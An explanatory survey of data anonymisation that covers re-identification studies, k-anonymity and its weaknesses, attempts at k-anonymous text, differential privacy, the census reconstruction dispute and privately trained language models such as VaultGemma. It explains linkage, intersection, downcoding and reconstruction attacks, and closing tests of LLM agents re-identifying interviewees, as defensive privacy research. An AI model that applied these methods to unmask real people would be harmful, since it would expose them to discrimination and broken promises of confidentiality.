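In a rich dataset, nearly every fact differs between people, so any fact may help identify someone if a reader can connect it with that person. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore dropped the usual division of columns into quasi-identifiers and others. In their model, anything the attacker knows about a target helps identify that target, even if it would identify nobody else.

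Sweeney first used demographic facts to re-identify people, but other facts can also identify them. She told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that any unique combination can lead to a re-identification if it appears both in a de-identified dataset and in one with names.

Developers can add birth dates, postcodes and even film titles to the categories a PII filter detects, but the next user may mention other identifying details, such as a choir or a rare breed of dog.

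Some facts are riskier than others. Golle's figures show that replacing a full birth date with a birth year makes people much harder to single out. A publisher can often reduce the risk by removing or generalizing the facts that are rarest and easiest to look up, even without a complete list of identifying facts.

### From a unique record to a named person

A person can be unique in a dataset without anyone being able to identify them. De Montjoye and colleagues measured how many people had a unique pattern of movements but did not identify them by name. To name someone, an attacker needs a second source that contains the name and some of the same facts. The target must appear in both sources, and the facts must match despite typing errors, house moves and out-of-date entries.

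Each of these steps can fail. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tested whether someone could match photographs of faces to DNA records by predicting visible traits. The success rate was fairly low even when the program used people's actual traits instead of predicted ones.

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) looked for attacks that had actually re-identified people and left out studies that only estimated the risk. It found 14 attacks, six of them on health data. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% to 48%.

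The average success rate means little, because the attackers had different aims. Sweeney's attack counts as identifying one record out of 135,000, although she was looking only for Weld. At the other extreme, an expert witness in a court case identified 18 out of 20 people from a cancer registry. Many of the datasets were also small, and the statistical method can give small datasets a relatively large weight.

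El Emam and colleagues put more weight on how well the publishers protected the data. Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met an existing standard. In one, researchers compared British census records with a household survey and reported 219 unique matches, but only eight confirmed ones. The other tested the Safe Harbor standard under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove a list of items, reduce birth dates to the year, and shorten ZIP codes to at most three digits.

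In the Safe Harbor test, a team commissioned by the US health department tried to match about 15,000 records of Hispanic patients with people in a commercial database. The hospital system checked the suspected matches and confirmed two, or 0.013% of the records. Barth-Jones cites the same test and adds that under Safe Harbor, Weld would have shared his sex, birth year and ZIP area with 7,299 other people. Even Sweeney estimated in 2007 that sex, birth year and three-digit ZIP code could identify only 0.04% of Americans in Safe Harbor data.

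These results strongly support the standard, but they come mostly from attempts to match a few demographic facts. An attacker who knew a patient's unusual illness or number of children would have more to work with. The review also includes only that one test of properly protected health data. In a *Correction* (2015), El Emam and colleagues stated that all four advise governments and companies on de-identification and that El Emam founded the company Privacy Analytics. They therefore have an interest in concluding that de-identification works, though this does not affect the hospital's count of two.

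Published attacks may also be a poor guide to how often re-identification happens. Failed attacks are less interesting to publish, so the published success rate may be too high. But some successes go unpublished too. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who used information from loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry.

### Which claims hold up

A later experiment tested both sides of the dispute, because its organisers could check the names. Volunteers in the Personal Genome Project publish their DNA and can add personal details. According to Schneier's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), Sweeney's team looked at 1,130 volunteers, of whom 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter lists and other public records, the team named 241 of the 579, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, counting nicknames as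 matches. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own lab, gives a range of 84% to 97%.

Barth-Jones was right that incomplete registers protect many people, since the team named fewer than half of those who had given all three facts. But his worry that many matches would be false did not hold here. Hayes reports that at least 121 of the 130 matches from voter lists alone (93%) were correct.

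The volunteers had published exact birth dates and full ZIP codes, which Safe Harbor forbids. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore argued in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that such results do not discredit de-identification itself. That argument is fair for tables of demographic facts, where coarser dates and places greatly reduce the number of matches.

The best-known percentages in this dispute answer different questions:

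| Source | Facts used | Singled out | Named and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golle | ZIP code, birth date, sex | 63% of Americans (estimate) | Not attempted |
| Narayanan and Shmatikov | Eight film ratings with dates | 99% of records | Two matches, neither confirmed |
| de Montjoye and colleagues | Four places and times | 95% of phone users | Not attempted |
| Schneier, on the Personal Genome Project | ZIP code, birth date, sex | Not reported | 241 of 579 named, most correctly |
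| El Emam and colleagues, on the Safe Harbor test | Facts left after Safe Harbor | Not reported | 2 of about 15,000 |

The evidence still supports the claim that a few ordinary facts can single out most people, though the figure for demographic facts should be Golle's 63%, not Sweeney's 87%. It also supports the claim that nobody can list all quasi-identifiers in advance. It does not show that an attacker could name 95% of phone users or 99% of Netflix subscribers, and Weld's case does not show that anyone with twenty dollars could find an ordinary patient.

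People can also be harmed when no one has confirmed their names. Hayes points out that a profile of one unnamed person is useful to an advertiser. He adds that if researchers have promised confidentiality, even a tentative identification breaks the promise.

The low rate in the Safe Harbor test is weak evidence about the risk from text. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reports that none of the six attacks on health data in the review involved clinical text. A doctor's note can describe a patient's job, family and accident in a few sentences, and those facts are not in separate columns that a hospital can shorten or delete. The paper recommends keeping such notes in a secure system where only approved researchers can read them and nobody can bring in a second dataset to match against them. This limits what a reader can look up, but it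 does not protect text that is already public.

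## k-anonymity and why it does not carry over to free text

Golle's estimates showed that vaguer facts leave people in larger groups. k-anonymity turns that observation into a rule a publisher can check before releasing a table. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed it in 1998, and Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002) gave the full definition. The publisher first decides which columns, such as postcode, age and sex, a reader could match against outside sources. These are called quasi-identifiers, and *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes them as the columns we assume the attacker knows. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of values in those columns occurs in at least *k* rows. Sweeney also assumes that each row describes a different person.

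### Six patients and k = 3

Suppose a clinic near the harbour town wants to share six records with researchers and has already deleted the names:

| Postcode | Age | Sex | Day seen | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | 42 | F | Monday | Asthma |
| 4103 | 45 | M | Tuesday | Depression |
| 4108 | 48 | F | Friday | Epilepsy |
| 4212 | 61 | M | Monday | Diabetes |
| 4215 | 66 | M | Wednesday | Diabetes |
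| 4219 | 68 | F | Thursday | Diabetes |

The clinic chooses postcode, age and sex as the quasi-identifier columns. Every row is unique on these, so the clinic has to make them vaguer. Generalisation replaces a value with a broader one, such as 45 with 40–49. Suppression removes a value, or a whole row, altogether. Here the clinic generalises postcodes and ages and suppresses sex:

| Postcode | Age | Sex | Day seen | Condition |
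|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410* | 40–49 | * | Monday | Asthma |
| 410* | 40–49 | * | Tuesday | Depression |
| 410* | 40–49 | * | Friday | Epilepsy |
| 421* | 60–69 | * | Monday | Diabetes |
| 421* | 60–69 | * | Wednesday | Diabetes |
| 421* | 60–69 | * | Thursday | Diabetes |

Each combination now occurs three times, so the table is 3-anonymous. Someone looking for a 45-year-old man from postcode 4103 finds three rows that could be his. A reader who matches any k-anonymous table with outside sources on the chosen columns always has at least *k* candidates left. Sweeney guarantees this only if the publisher has chosen every column that outsiders can look up.

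Three matching rows in the clinic's table describe three different people, so at least three people must fit the description. The clinic can establish this without knowing how many people in the region are in their forties.

### What a reader can still learn

A neighbour knows that a 66-year-old man from postcode 4215 went to the clinic. Three rows match him, and all three list diabetes, so the neighbour learns his diagnosis without finding out which row is his. This is a homogeneity attack, and a larger *k* prevents it only if the larger group contains other conditions.

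Another reader saw the 45-year-old man in the waiting room on Tuesday. Only one of his three candidate rows lists Tuesday, so this reader can tell that he has depression. The clinic left the day unchanged because it assumed that nobody would know it. Sweeney's definition depends on assumptions like this one, and she acknowledges that a publisher cannot always know what each recipient knows. She suggests contracts and policies to cover the remaining risk.

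The third problem can arise even if the clinic makes no mistake. Suppose the same man also went to a hospital, which publishes its own 3-anonymous table. The three hospital rows that fit him list depression, migraine and a broken wrist. If he went to both places for the same condition, it must be depression, because that is the only condition on both lists.

Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, measured how often such an intersection attack works. They drew two samples sharing 5,000 people from each of two census datasets, and made each sample 5-anonymous separately. The attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. The second dataset had 247 occupations, but the first had only 14, so a person's two lists of possible occupations often had several in common.

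The attack would probably succeed less often on hospital data. The attacker in the experiment knew who was in both samples, and each person's occupation was the same in both, whereas a patient may visit two hospitals for different reasons. Larger values of *k* also made the attack less successful. Ganta and colleagues add that the designers of these methods never meant them for independent releases about the same people, but a hospital can't stop another hospital from publishing.

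### l-diversity

l-diversity is a repair for the homogeneity problem. It requires each group to contain at least *l* well-represented values in the sensitive column, which in the simplest version means *l* different values. The clinic's second group has only one, diabetes. To get more, the clinic could merge the groups into one, with postcode 4*** and ages 40–69. The merged group has four conditions, but the researchers can no longer compare patients in their forties with patients in their sixties.

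Half of the merged group still has diabetes, so a reader who guesses diabetes has an even chance of being right. A stricter version therefore uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If a fraction *p* of the group has each condition, the group passes when:

−Σ *p* log *p* ≥ log *l*

By this measure the merged group counts as having about 3.5 conditions instead of four.

A reader given *l* possible conditions can still rule some out. Someone who knows that a patient is a bus driver can probably rule out epilepsy. Intersection also remains possible, because two varied lists may share only one value. Ganta and colleagues found that l-diversity reduced the damage from their attack but did not prevent it, and that it required much larger groups. In the larger census dataset, groups averaged 45 people at *k* = 10, and adding the requirement *l* = 5 raised the average to almost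 450.

### Cohen's attacks

The waiting-room attack works because the clinic overlooked a column. But *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) shows that generalised data can leak even when the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier.

Publishers want their data to stay useful, so a program may generalise values only as much as k-anonymity requires. Cohen calls such a program minimal. If all three patients in a group were women, a minimal program would have left their sex in the table. A reader who knows that the clinic used a minimal program can therefore conclude from the asterisks that each group contains both sexes. If the reader also knows that two of the patients in their forties are women, they can infer that the third is a man.

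Cohen calls this recovery of hidden detail downcoding, and proves that it works on a large scale for certain kinds of data. In the more natural of two constructions, the records form clusters of about *k*, and roughly one record per cluster is much noisier than the rest. An attacker who knows the general shape of the data, but nothing about any individual, can recover finer values for a fixed share of the records. The attack works against every minimal program that generalises in fixed steps, such as from city to country. It also works against l-diversity, which adds no protection when every column is a quasi-identifier.

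Nobody has shown that real releases are vulnerable to downcoding. Cohen constructed the data for the proof, did not test existing software, and knows of no free package that guarantees minimal output. Cohen still argues that even a contrived counterexample shows the protection depends on an assumption about the data that publishers have not stated.

Cohen's other attack used real records that Harvard and MIT had published on 476,532 students of their online courses on the platform EdX, with *k* = 5. Specialists prepared the release to comply with the US law on student records. They enforced *k* = 5 separately on each of 17 sets of columns, such as a student's sex, birth year, country and forum posts in one course. When Cohen combined the sets, 7.1% of the students were unique, or 1.9% after allowing for details that students had left blank.

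The specialists had also left course certificates out of all 17 sets, although students display them on LinkedIn. Cohen searched LinkedIn for 135 students and matched three, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%. All three had failed to complete a course, which their LinkedIn pages did not mention. After Cohen reported the problem, the universities replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

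Three matches out of 135 is a low rate, and Cohen could not confirm them because the university's ethics board ruled out contacting the students. Still, experts de-identified the EdX data and misjudged what outsiders could look up. That makes the release a good counterexample to the earlier argument by El Emam and colleagues that successful attacks mostly involve data that experts did not de-identify to an existing standard.

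### Singling out

European data protection law mentions singling out as one way of identifying a person. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) turns this into a mathematical test. An attacker sees only the published table and tries to write a description that fits exactly one person in the original data.

Some descriptions succeed by luck. Among 365 random people, the chance that exactly one was born on 15 March is:

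365 × 1/365 × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 0.37

Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so narrow that they would almost never fit anyone in the data by chance. A k-anonymous table with many columns helps an attacker write such a description, because the values that a group shares may fit its *k* members and hardly anyone else. The attacker then adds a condition that one person in *k* meets. For *k* = 3, this could be a birthday between January and April, which fits exactly one of the three with a probability of 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² ≈ 44%. As *k* grows, the probability falls towards 37%, so a larger *k* gives almost no protection.

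This attack does much less harm than re-identification, because the attacker gets no name and cannot tell whether the description singles anyone out. Cohen and Nissim treat resistance to it as a minimum standard, and conclude that a method that allows such attacks cannot be said to prevent singling out. The Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's data protection advisers, had concluded that k-anonymity does prevent it.

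### Why publishers still use it

k-anonymity is easy to explain to a patient or a hospital board, and an auditor can check it by counting rows. It also keeps one row per person, which researchers like. Cohen says that such methods are widely used and that five is a common choice for *k*. Guidance from the US education department says that statisticians consider three the absolute minimum.

Defenders of k-anonymity can also point out that several of these attacks did not break its guarantee. The neighbour learned a diagnosis without finding the right row, and Cohen's LinkedIn search used a column that the publisher had left out of the guarantee. Downcoding does break k-anonymity, but Cohen proved this only for data constructed for the purpose. K-anonymity gives real protection against matching for a single table with a few well-understood columns, a limited set of recipients and a *k* well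 above the minimum.

### From tables to answers

Suppose the chemistry teacher's school collects anonymous messages from its 60 staff and lets managers ask an AI assistant about them. A manager asks about a message on gambling debts, and the assistant answers that the writer teaches science, which is true of five of the staff. A week later, another manager asks about the same message and learns that the writer used to work at sea. That is also true of five of the staff, but only the chemistry teacher is in both groups.

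A check that required each answer to fit at least five people would pass both. Nor is the overlap an unlucky coincidence. If former sailors are spread at random among the staff, the chance that none of the other four science teachers is one of them is:

(55 × 54 × 53 × 52) / (59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ≈ 0.75

So about three times in four, two answers like these leave only the writer.

Sweeney described the same problem for tables. She proposed basing each new release on the earlier ones, or treating every column already published as a quasi-identifier. A hospital that publishes once a year can do this, but the school's assistant would need a record of everything it had told anyone about each message, and that record would still omit what the managers had learned elsewhere. The assistant also has no last release after which someone could do the final count.

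The assistant's answers have no fixed columns either, so the school would have to treat every fact as a quasi-identifier. *C-sanitized (2014)* describes kᵐ-anonymity, a variant for data such as search logs, in which any *m* items an attacker knows about someone must fit at least *k* people. The two answers would meet this standard for *k* = 5 if *m* = 1, but not if *m* = 2. *C-sanitized* found few privacy models for plain text, and the earlier ones it discusses need a large, preferably uniform collection of documents, such as one company's e-mails.

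A single forum post or chatbot answer has no other rows to count, so someone would have to count the people in the world who fit it. Sweeney considered a standard of this kind, called k-map, but thought it could be extremely difficult for a publisher to apply because it depends on outside data the publisher hasn't seen. k-anonymity avoids this difficulty by counting rows instead.

### Attempts at k-anonymous text

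A database of people can stand in for the missing table. *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision (2022)* uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. The software looks up which people in the graph fit each combination of terms in a document, and if fewer than *k* fit, it masks at least one of the terms. The result depends on what the graph contains. If the graph omits the teacher's years on trawlers, the software has no basis for masking them.

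Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, trained a model to match Wikipedia biographies with 728,321 profiles of people. Their software masks one word at a time, always choosing the word that most reduces the model's confidence in the right person, until that person is no longer among the model's top *K* guesses. They then tested the masked texts on other matching models:

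| What the software masked | Share of words masked | Biographies matched to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 99.6% |
| All named entities | 27% | 80% |
| All words that also appear in the profile | 32% | 32% |
| Words chosen by the method, moderate setting | 36% | 4% |
| Words chosen by the method, strict setting | 44% | 0% |

The method protects people much better than removing names and places does, but at the strict setting it removes almost half of the text. Ordinary writing would probably lose less, because the test used encyclopaedia biographies, which consist mostly of identifying facts, and gave the attacker a complete list of candidates. In early trials, human readers could hardly identify anyone even after light masking. However, *K* here is only a position in one model's ranking. A person in eleventh place is not indistinguishable from the ten above, and a better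 model may rank that person first. Morris and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee.

*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling (2025)* applies the idea to training on medical reports. At its basic setting, the language model does not learn to produce any term that occurs in only one patient's reports. Raising the threshold protects more terms but can make the model slightly less useful. However, the rule counts patients for each term separately, so it can allow two terms that each occur in several patients' reports but have only one patient in common, like the school's two answers.

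Other researchers estimate *k* for a text instead of enforcing it. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) defines *k* as the number of people worldwide who fit what the text says. Its system, BRANCH, has a language model list the personal facts in a text and decide which ones depend on each other. The model then estimates the share of people each fact applies to, counting only people who fit the facts it depends on. Social anxiety, for example, is much more common among autistic people than in the general population. The system multiplies the size of the population by all of these shares, much as the previous section did for the chemistry teacher.

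Zheng and colleagues compared the results with estimates that human annotators had built from published statistics. With OpenAI's o3-mini, BRANCH came within a factor of five of the human estimates for 73% of the texts. That is accurate enough to tell a thousand people from a million, but not to enforce a threshold of five, since an estimate of five could mean one person or 25. The researchers suggest using BRANCH like a password strength meter, to warn people before they post. They also warn that *k* = 1 does not mean that anyone on the internet could identify the writer.

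Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, tried using such an estimate as a target. A small model on the user's side rewrites each prompt before it goes to a larger outside model. They tuned the instructions for six small models to produce good answers and a high estimated *k*. They scored *k* on a logarithmic scale where 100 stands for 400 million people. The tuning changed the average scores by less than five points.

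The scores were also hard to believe. After tuning, one model passed on 67% of the PII in the prompts, yet its rewritten prompts scored 89, which corresponds to about 50 million people. Li and colleagues acknowledge not checking their estimates against real population statistics. They suspect that the estimator often fell back on the full 400 million when it had no basis for a lower number. If so, it could treat an unusual detail as harmless because no census records it, such as a chemistry teacher having once worked on trawlers.

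## What differential privacy guarantees and what it leaves open

k-anonymity sets a condition on a published table, and readers can get round it if they know something the publisher did not expect. Differential privacy sets a condition on the computation that produces the output, which may be a table, a single statistic or a language model. It limits how much one person's data can change the output, and the limit holds whatever else the reader knows.

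Suppose the chemistry teacher's school announces how many of its 60 staff have used a counselling service. In March the number is 12. The teacher leaves, nothing else changes, and in April the number is 11, so anyone who knows who left can conclude that the teacher had used the service. To prevent this, the school could add or subtract a random amount from each count before announcing it. If it announced 14 and then 10, or 11 and then 13, nobody could tell from the counts whether the teacher had used the service.

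### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. The eScience Center (2025), a Dutch research organisation, gives the example of two databases that are identical except for someone called Anne. Either Anne is missing from one of them, or one of the entries in her row is different. A randomised computation *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible outputs:

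Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The limit applies in both directions because the two datasets can be swapped. When ε (epsilon) is small and δ (delta) is zero, every output is almost as likely with Anne's data as without it. If both were zero, nobody's data could affect the output, so the output would be useless.

The usual method for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which gives an error of *x* a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|*x*|). One person changes the true count by at most one, and so changes the density of any announced figure by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8.

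The δ term allows rare exceptions. A program that published each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 10,000 people and δ = 1/1,000, it would expose ten of them on average, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

People can also add the noise themselves, before anyone collects their data. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, Ted describes a survey about illegal drugs. Each participant secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then answers yes 75% of the time, and anyone else 25%. The ratio between these probabilities is three, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If 400 out of 1,000 people answer yes, about 250 of those answers came from the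 second coin. That leaves 150 yes answers among about 500 truthful ones, so roughly 30% of the participants use drugs.

### From epsilon to belief

By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies a reader's odds by the ratio of how likely that output is under each possibility. Differential privacy caps the ratio at e^ε. If δ is zero and the reader starts with a belief of probability *p*, the belief can rise to at most:

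e^ε *p* / (1 − *p* + e^ε *p*)

| Starting belief | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 97% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 99.97% |

If a reader starts with a 1% suspicion, differential privacy at ε = 1 keeps it weak, but ε = 8 allows it to become near certainty. These are upper limits, and most outputs change a reader's belief much less.

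Differential privacy limits only how much including a person's data can change what a reader believes about them. The starting belief is what the reader would think after seeing the same release computed without that data. For example, a medical study might raise an insurer's estimate of someone's cancer risk from 1% to 10% even if that person took no part, and differential privacy does not limit this rise. If the person did take part and ε was 0.1, their data could raise the estimate from 10% to at most 10.9%.

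### Repeated releases

If one computation has ε = 0.5 and another has ε = 1, publishing both gives a combined ε of at most 1.5. The noise in each is independent, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add. This property, called composition, is the main advantage of differential privacy over k-anonymity. Unlike the clinic's and the hospital's tables in the previous section, differentially private releases have a known limit on how much they leak together, even if the institutions don't coordinate.

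The limit on privacy loss still grows with each release. A clinic that publishes one statistic a month at ε = 0.5 reaches a total ε of 8 after 16 months. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, warns that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy", so someone has to keep a running total and stop answering at some point. Dwork also calls the choice of ε a social question, because people are in many databases over a lifetime.

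The school's AI assistant from the previous section could answer managers' questions about the staff as a group in this way, but not questions about a single message. An answer such as "The writer teaches science" depends entirely on one person's data, so adding enough noise to hide that person would make the answer useless.

### Why no useful release can prevent every inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stronger goal that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that a reader could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that this is impossible. In her example, a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. A reader who has heard that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Gross's height, even if Gross is not in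 it.

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) extends the argument to any useful release by treating the published information as the key to a code. Suppose someone's secret is the digit 3, and the next figure published from the database ends in 7. An informant who knows both digits adds them and tells the reader only the last digit of the sum, which is 0. The 0 alone reveals nothing about the secret, because every digit from 0 to 9 is still possible. Once the figure is published, the reader subtracts 7 from 10 and gets 3.

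Any release from which readers learn something they could not have guessed can serve as the key to a secret that an informant has encrypted. Adding noise does not prevent this, because the informant can use an error-correcting code that works with approximate figures. Dwork and Naor concede that such an informant is "arguably contrived", but one is enough for the proof. Ordinary encryption avoids the problem because the intended recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but with a public database the honest researcher and the attacker may be the same person.

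Differential privacy compares what happens with a person's data in the database to what happens without it. Dwork illustrates this with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premiums. The insurer would have done so even if she had refused to take part, so the harm comes from the finding and not from her data. The finding may also help her by persuading her to stop smoking.

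Han and Wang object to this division in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, arguing that other people's records can be accurate enough evidence to disclose private information about someone. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), traditional disclosure control also used a different test, comparing what a reader could learn about a person from a release with what the reader would have known without it. By that test, the smoking study does disclose something about Mary.

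Dwork's division is reasonable for medical statistics, because a publisher who had to prevent all such inferences could not publish the study. It is less reassuring to someone whose employer has correctly guessed their illness. A language model makes the same kind of guess from general patterns when it estimates the chemistry teacher's age.

### The census dispute

The US Census Bureau provided the largest test of these ideas. It publishes tables for areas as small as a city block, and each table narrows down who could live there. If a block has three residents with a mean age of 40 and a median age of 35, and the oldest is 62, the youngest must be 3 × 40 − 35 − 62 = 23. With enough tables, a computer can work out a record for every resident. The Bureau used its 2010 tables to reconstruct a record for each of the 308,745,538 people in the census. It then linked the records to commercial data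 containing names, and confirmed 52 million matches, or 17% of the population.

The Bureau used this result to justify adopting differential privacy for the 2020 census. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, replied in 2022 that the experiment had no control group. They simulated how many records would match by chance and concluded that chance would produce most of the matches. This is plausible for a crowded block. If each of 100 people is equally likely to have any of 150 combinations of age and sex, a combination picked at random fits at least one of them about 49% of the time.

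John Abowd and colleagues at the Bureau answered in 2023 with a more careful analysis. They reported that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct. For 3.4 million people in such blocks whose race or ethnicity was unusual for the block, an attacker could infer it with 95% accuracy. Chance does not explain this result, because guessing the block's most common race or ethnicity would be wrong for every one of them. Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the original figure, but the later evidence shows that the tables did reveal confidential information.

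How much harm it could do is less clear. An attacker would need a commercial list to get names, and would mainly learn a person's race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know. A presentation of NIST's draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warns that noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias. An error of three people hardly matters in a town of 10,000, but it is serious for a community of 12. The new tables are therefore often least accurate for the people who were most exposed in the old ones.

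Jane Bambauer, Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Rathindra Sarathy argued in 2014 that differential privacy forces a choice between useless answers and an ε too large to protect anyone. The problem is clear in averages of very unequal amounts, such as incomes. If one resident of a town might earn 100 million dollars, the noise must be large enough to hide that income. For an average over 1,000 people at ε = 0.5, the noise would have a scale of about 200,000 dollars. The usual remedy is to cap every income at, say, 200,000 dollars before averaging, which reduces the scale to 400 dollars. The capped average is too low if many people earn more than the cap, so the criticism is partly right, but it overstates how stark the choice is.

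Josep Domingo-Ferrer, David Sánchez and Alberto Blanco-Justicia objected in 2021 that many organisations that adopt differential privacy keep their results accurate by choosing a large ε, at which the guarantee means little. The US Census Bureau's 2020 redistricting tables used a total ε of 17.14 for data on people. At that value, the guarantee would still hold if the tables raised an attacker's estimate of the chance that something is true of a person from one in a million to about 97%.

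Defenders reply that the formula describes the worst case, an attacker who already knows everyone else's record. They add that the Bureau divided its total ε across many tables and levels of geography, so no single figure used much of it. In machine learning, training with a fairly large ε has also defeated many practical attacks that the formula does not rule out. These are good reasons to expect protection, but they depend on what known attackers can do. At ε = 17, researchers have to evaluate differential privacy much as they evaluate other methods, by trying to break it.

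Buyers may not notice when a vendor overstates what differential privacy guarantees. NIST notes that a vendor may promise its differentially private software makes re-identification impossible, and that a lack of standards makes the technique harder to use well.

### Training a language model

For each training example, software calculates a gradient, which describes how to adjust the language model's internal numbers so that it predicts that example better. An unusual example, such as a page with someone's phone number, can produce a large gradient and leave a trace in the model. Differentially private training first shrinks, or "clips", any gradient longer than a fixed limit, which limits the effect of any one example. It then adds up the clipped gradients in a batch and adds random noise in proportion to that limit.

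*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters that was trained entirely this way. The training text contained 13 trillion tokens, divided into about 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 training steps used a random batch of about 518,000 sequences. A given sequence therefore had about one chance in 25,000 of being in any one batch, and this uncertainty keeps the privacy loss from each step very small. Over the whole training, ε was at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

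An ε of 2 is strong by the standards of this field. The δ is weaker than it looks, because multiplying it by the 13 billion sequences gives about 1.4. By the crude measure used earlier, a program could leak about one whole sequence and still satisfy the definition. Noisy training does not fail in that all-or-nothing way, but the guarantee alone does not rule out such a failure.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the model for memorisation. They took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. They found no memorised passages, while every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some. The test would miss a fact that the model had learned but expressed in other words. They had also filtered certain personal information out of the data beforehand, as Google had for Gemma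 2, so they combined a PII filter with differential privacy.

### Whose data the guarantee protects

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, not one document or one person. A long document may fill several sequences. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues count each copy separately.

The definition extends to groups of records, but the protection weakens quickly as the group grows. Dwork and Naor show that if ε is the limit for one record, the limit for *c* records is *c* × ε. With ε = 2, this simple calculation gives a limit of 14 for seven copies of a sequence. For someone who has written 50 forum posts in 50 different sequences, it gives 100, which is too high to rule anything out. More careful accounting may give lower limits, but they still rise with the number of records.

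A company could protect all of a person's data if it knew which data belonged to whom. This is practical for text typed on a phone, where each user has a device or an account. On the open web, nobody can reliably collect all the posts one person has written under different usernames, let alone everything others have written about that person.

Many developers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which an existing model learns from a smaller collection such as a hospital's notes. This can protect the notes, but Sinha and colleagues point out that it does not remove anything the model had already memorised from the web. Using differential privacy at either stage of training also does not protect the original files, which a thief can still copy from the developer's server.

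### The cost in quality

VaultGemma scores about as well as a model from 2019, and well below a comparable Google model trained without noise:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11% | 40% | 6% |

The largest loss is in general knowledge, which often depends on details that few documents mention. Some loss may be unavoidable. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) summarises theoretical work showing that when data contain many rare subgroups, a model must memorise some examples to be accurate about them.

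A privately trained model may also produce false claims about what it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43% of claims from the privately trained VaultGemma were correct, compared with 52% for Gemma 3. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 40%, about the same as GPT-2, which was released before the relevant Wikipedia articles existed.

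In a second experiment, they fine-tuned an older model on about 20,000 newer articles. When they trained it without noise, 38% of its claims about AI topics were correct. With ε = 8, the figure was 32%, slightly below the 33% it scored before fine-tuning. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about which claims the source supported, but the judges also found more unsupported claims from the model trained with noise. This is a serious drawback for a hospital, since a false statement about a patient can do harm even though it leaks nothing.

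### Private rewriting and decoding

Private training requires a dataset large enough to hide each person's contribution. Someone publishing a single message has no such dataset, so the message itself must be randomized, as the answers were in the drug survey, and a text contains far more information than a yes-or-no answer.

One method, DP-MLM, replaces each word with a random choice from the words a language model rates as fitting. A smaller ε makes the choice more random. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* tested it on the 53 Anthropic interview transcripts that Li's attack had re-identified. With ε = 10 per token, none of three attacking models re-identified anyone, but the rewritten transcripts retained none of the information the test counted as useful to researchers. With ε = 140, the transcripts retained 59% of that information, and the three models re-identified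 between four and ten interviewees.

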